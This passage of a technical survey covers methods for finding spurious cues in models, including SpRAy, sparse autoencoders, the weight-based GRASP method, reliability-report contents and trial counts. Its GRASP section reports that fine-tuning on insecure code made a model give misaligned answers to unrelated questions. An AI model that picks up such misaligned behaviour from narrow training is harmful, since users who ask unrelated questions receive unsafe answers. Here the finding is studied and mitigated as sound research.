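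Comparing many explanations at once seems to work better than studying them one by one. Delzer and Bender found the black bar in their tissue images using SpRAy, which works this way. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) similarly collected the moments in recordings that most influenced a classifier, looked for recurring sounds, and had people review them. This reliably exposed shortcuts, such as using laughter to detect applause. The method assumes that the cue occurs at particular moments and that a listener can recognize it. A faint hum from one microphone that lasts throughout a recording would probably meet neither condition.

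Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, might reveal cues that people can't see or hear. But according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they have shown promise mainly when the spurious features are simple, and often fail on data unlike the training data.

### Reading a cue from changes in the weights

Another approach examines how training changed the model, rather than the inputs. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained further on a narrow task. Each training example changes the model's weights slightly. If all the examples share an incidental trait, such as a malicious tone, their changes for that trait add up in one direction, while the changes for the task itself spread over many directions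 because the examples cover different subjects. The largest single component of the total weight change should correspond to the trait.

They prove that this works under certain assumptions. Let S be the average strength of the trait's contribution, T the strength of the task's average contribution, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the match between the largest component and the trait is at least

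1 − 2T / (S·√r) − (a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows)

If the trait is twice as strong as the task and the task spreads over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8 with plenty of data. The guaranteed minimum falls to zero if the two are equally strong and the task spreads over only four directions.

The proof assumes that the trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example and that the task is complex. It also assumes that the model does not already predict the link between trait and task, since training on a link it already predicts would change the weights little. An earlier experiment supports this last assumption. Training on insecure code made a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but training on the same code presented as teaching material did not.

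GRASP, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues built on this result, trains the model once to find the largest component, then retrains from the original model while blocking any change in that direction. After ordinary training on insecure code, a coding model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, not counting incoherent ones. With GRASP it gave none, and it still wrote vulnerable code, as it was trained to do, 92.3% of the time, down from 93.9%. In another test, they trained a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. The model's average probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary training, but only to 0.397 with GRASP.

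A trait that runs through every example is the kind of diffuse cue that UNMASK misses. But the tests used models that generate text, and a cue in a classifier usually differs between the classes. In the Yelp data, Shakespeare's style goes with high ratings and Hemingway's with low ones, so no trait runs through all the reviews. Judging sentiment may also be too simple a task, in which case the largest component could be the task itself. A weak cue, or one the model already predicts, such as snow behind polar bears, would break the assumption about surprise.

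GRASP also doesn't name the cue. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues knew which side effect to expect in each experiment and measured it directly. When the assumptions fail, the guarantee no longer holds, but the procedure would still block the largest component. The researchers suggest checking whether one component is clearly larger than the others. In the two smaller models, the largest was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as large as the next. Even then, a tester has to work out what the component represents before deciding to remove it.

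### What a reliability report should contain

None of these searches is complete, so a report on a model's reliability should state which cues the tests covered and how the model did on each. The Yelp tests by Zhou and colleagues show that an average can hide large differences between cues. The table compares A2R with causal rationalization (CR), the two methods that classify a review from selected parts of it. All the cues were at full strength.

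| Cue | A2R, macro F1 gap | CR, macro F1 gap | A2R, accuracy gap | CR, accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | 0.098 | 0.208 | 0.097 | 0.107 |
| Synonym | 0.049 | 0.153 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| Category | 0.004 | 0.172 | 0.004 | 0.086 |
| Register | 0.320 | 0.103 | 0.298 | 0.058 |
| Author style | 0.362 | 0.216 | 0.326 | 0.090 |
| Average | 0.167 | 0.170 | 0.155 | 0.085 |
| Worst | 0.362 | 0.216 | 0.326 | 0.107 |

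A2R and CR have nearly the same average macro F1 gap (0.167 and 0.170), but A2R's worst gap is 0.362, compared with 0.216 for CR. CR is therefore the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which cue to expect. Testing only the category cue would have put A2R far ahead, while testing only the register cue would have favored CR. A report should therefore list the result for each type of cue and give the worst gap next to the average.

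A2R and CR appear tied only in macro F1. Their average accuracy gaps differ, at 0.155 for A2R and 0.085 for CR. Reporting both scores lets readers see when a conclusion depends on one of them.

A report needs to include accuracy as well as the worst gap, because a model that gives every review three stars has a gap of zero. The next table gives each model's largest accuracy gap over the five cues and its lowest accuracy on any of the five anti-test sets. It also adds BERT with ordinary training and shows how the results change with the strength of the cue, λ.

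| Cue strength in training | BERT, worst gap | A2R, worst gap | CR, worst gap | BERT, lowest accuracy | A2R, lowest accuracy | CR, lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 27.1 points | 32.6 points | 10.7 points | 33.3% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
| λ = 0.8 | 11.6 points | 24.4 points | 4.5 points | 47.7% | 25.6% | 47.4% |
| λ = 0.6 | 7.2 points | 13.4 points | 2.5 points | 52.4% | 36.7% | 46.4% |

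CR has the smallest worst gap at every strength, but at λ = 0.6 BERT was more accurate than CR on all five anti-test sets. CR lost less accuracy when the cue reversed, but it was also less accurate before the reversal. CR is the better choice only if the training data contain a nearly perfect spurious correlation, which readers could not learn from results at λ = 1 alone.

Researchers can also check accuracy on unaltered data, because the normal test set contains the planted cue and models that use it score higher there. After training with "honestly" at full strength, BERT classified 54.0% of the original reviews correctly, A2R 48.1% and CR 46.0%. Unaltered data can also contain cues that nobody planted, so a model with high accuracy on it may still rely on them.

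Finally, a report should list what nobody tested. For CR on the Yelp reviews, a short version might read:

> We trained the model with each of five cues at full strength. When we reversed the cue, accuracy fell by 5.8 points (register) to 10.7 points (the word "honestly"). The lowest accuracy after a reversal was 40.6%, for author style. On unaltered reviews, the model trained with "honestly" was right 46.0% of the time. We did not test topic, review length, capital letters, combinations of cues or reviews from other websites.

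### How many trials a claim needs

A report that a cue caused no failures means little without the number of trials. Suppose a tester adds a cue to 300 reviews that a model classifies correctly, and the model is still right every time. If the true failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − f)^300

This equals 5% when f is 0.00994. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, so 30 trials would give a limit of about 10%, and a limit of 0.1% would take 3,000 trials.

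The trials also have to be independent. Ten edited versions of the same review provide much less evidence than edits of ten different reviews. For the UNMASK pattern with the highest odds ratio, 55 successful edits came from 27 different examples, and Ravuru and Srivastava rightly used the smaller number in their test. In the insecure-code experiment, GRASP's record of no misaligned answers comes from asking eight questions 100 times each. Having no failures in 800 answers puts the average failure rate on those eight questions below about 0.4%, but they are a small sample of everything a user might ask.

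The 1% limit applies only to the cue that the tester added, at the strength used in training and in the kind of review tested. Keeping the limit at 1% for several cues at once requires more trials for each. If a tester tries 20 cues with 300 trials each and sees no failures, the limit that holds for all 20 at once with 95% confidence is about 2% per cue. This limit doesn't apply to cues the tester didn't try.
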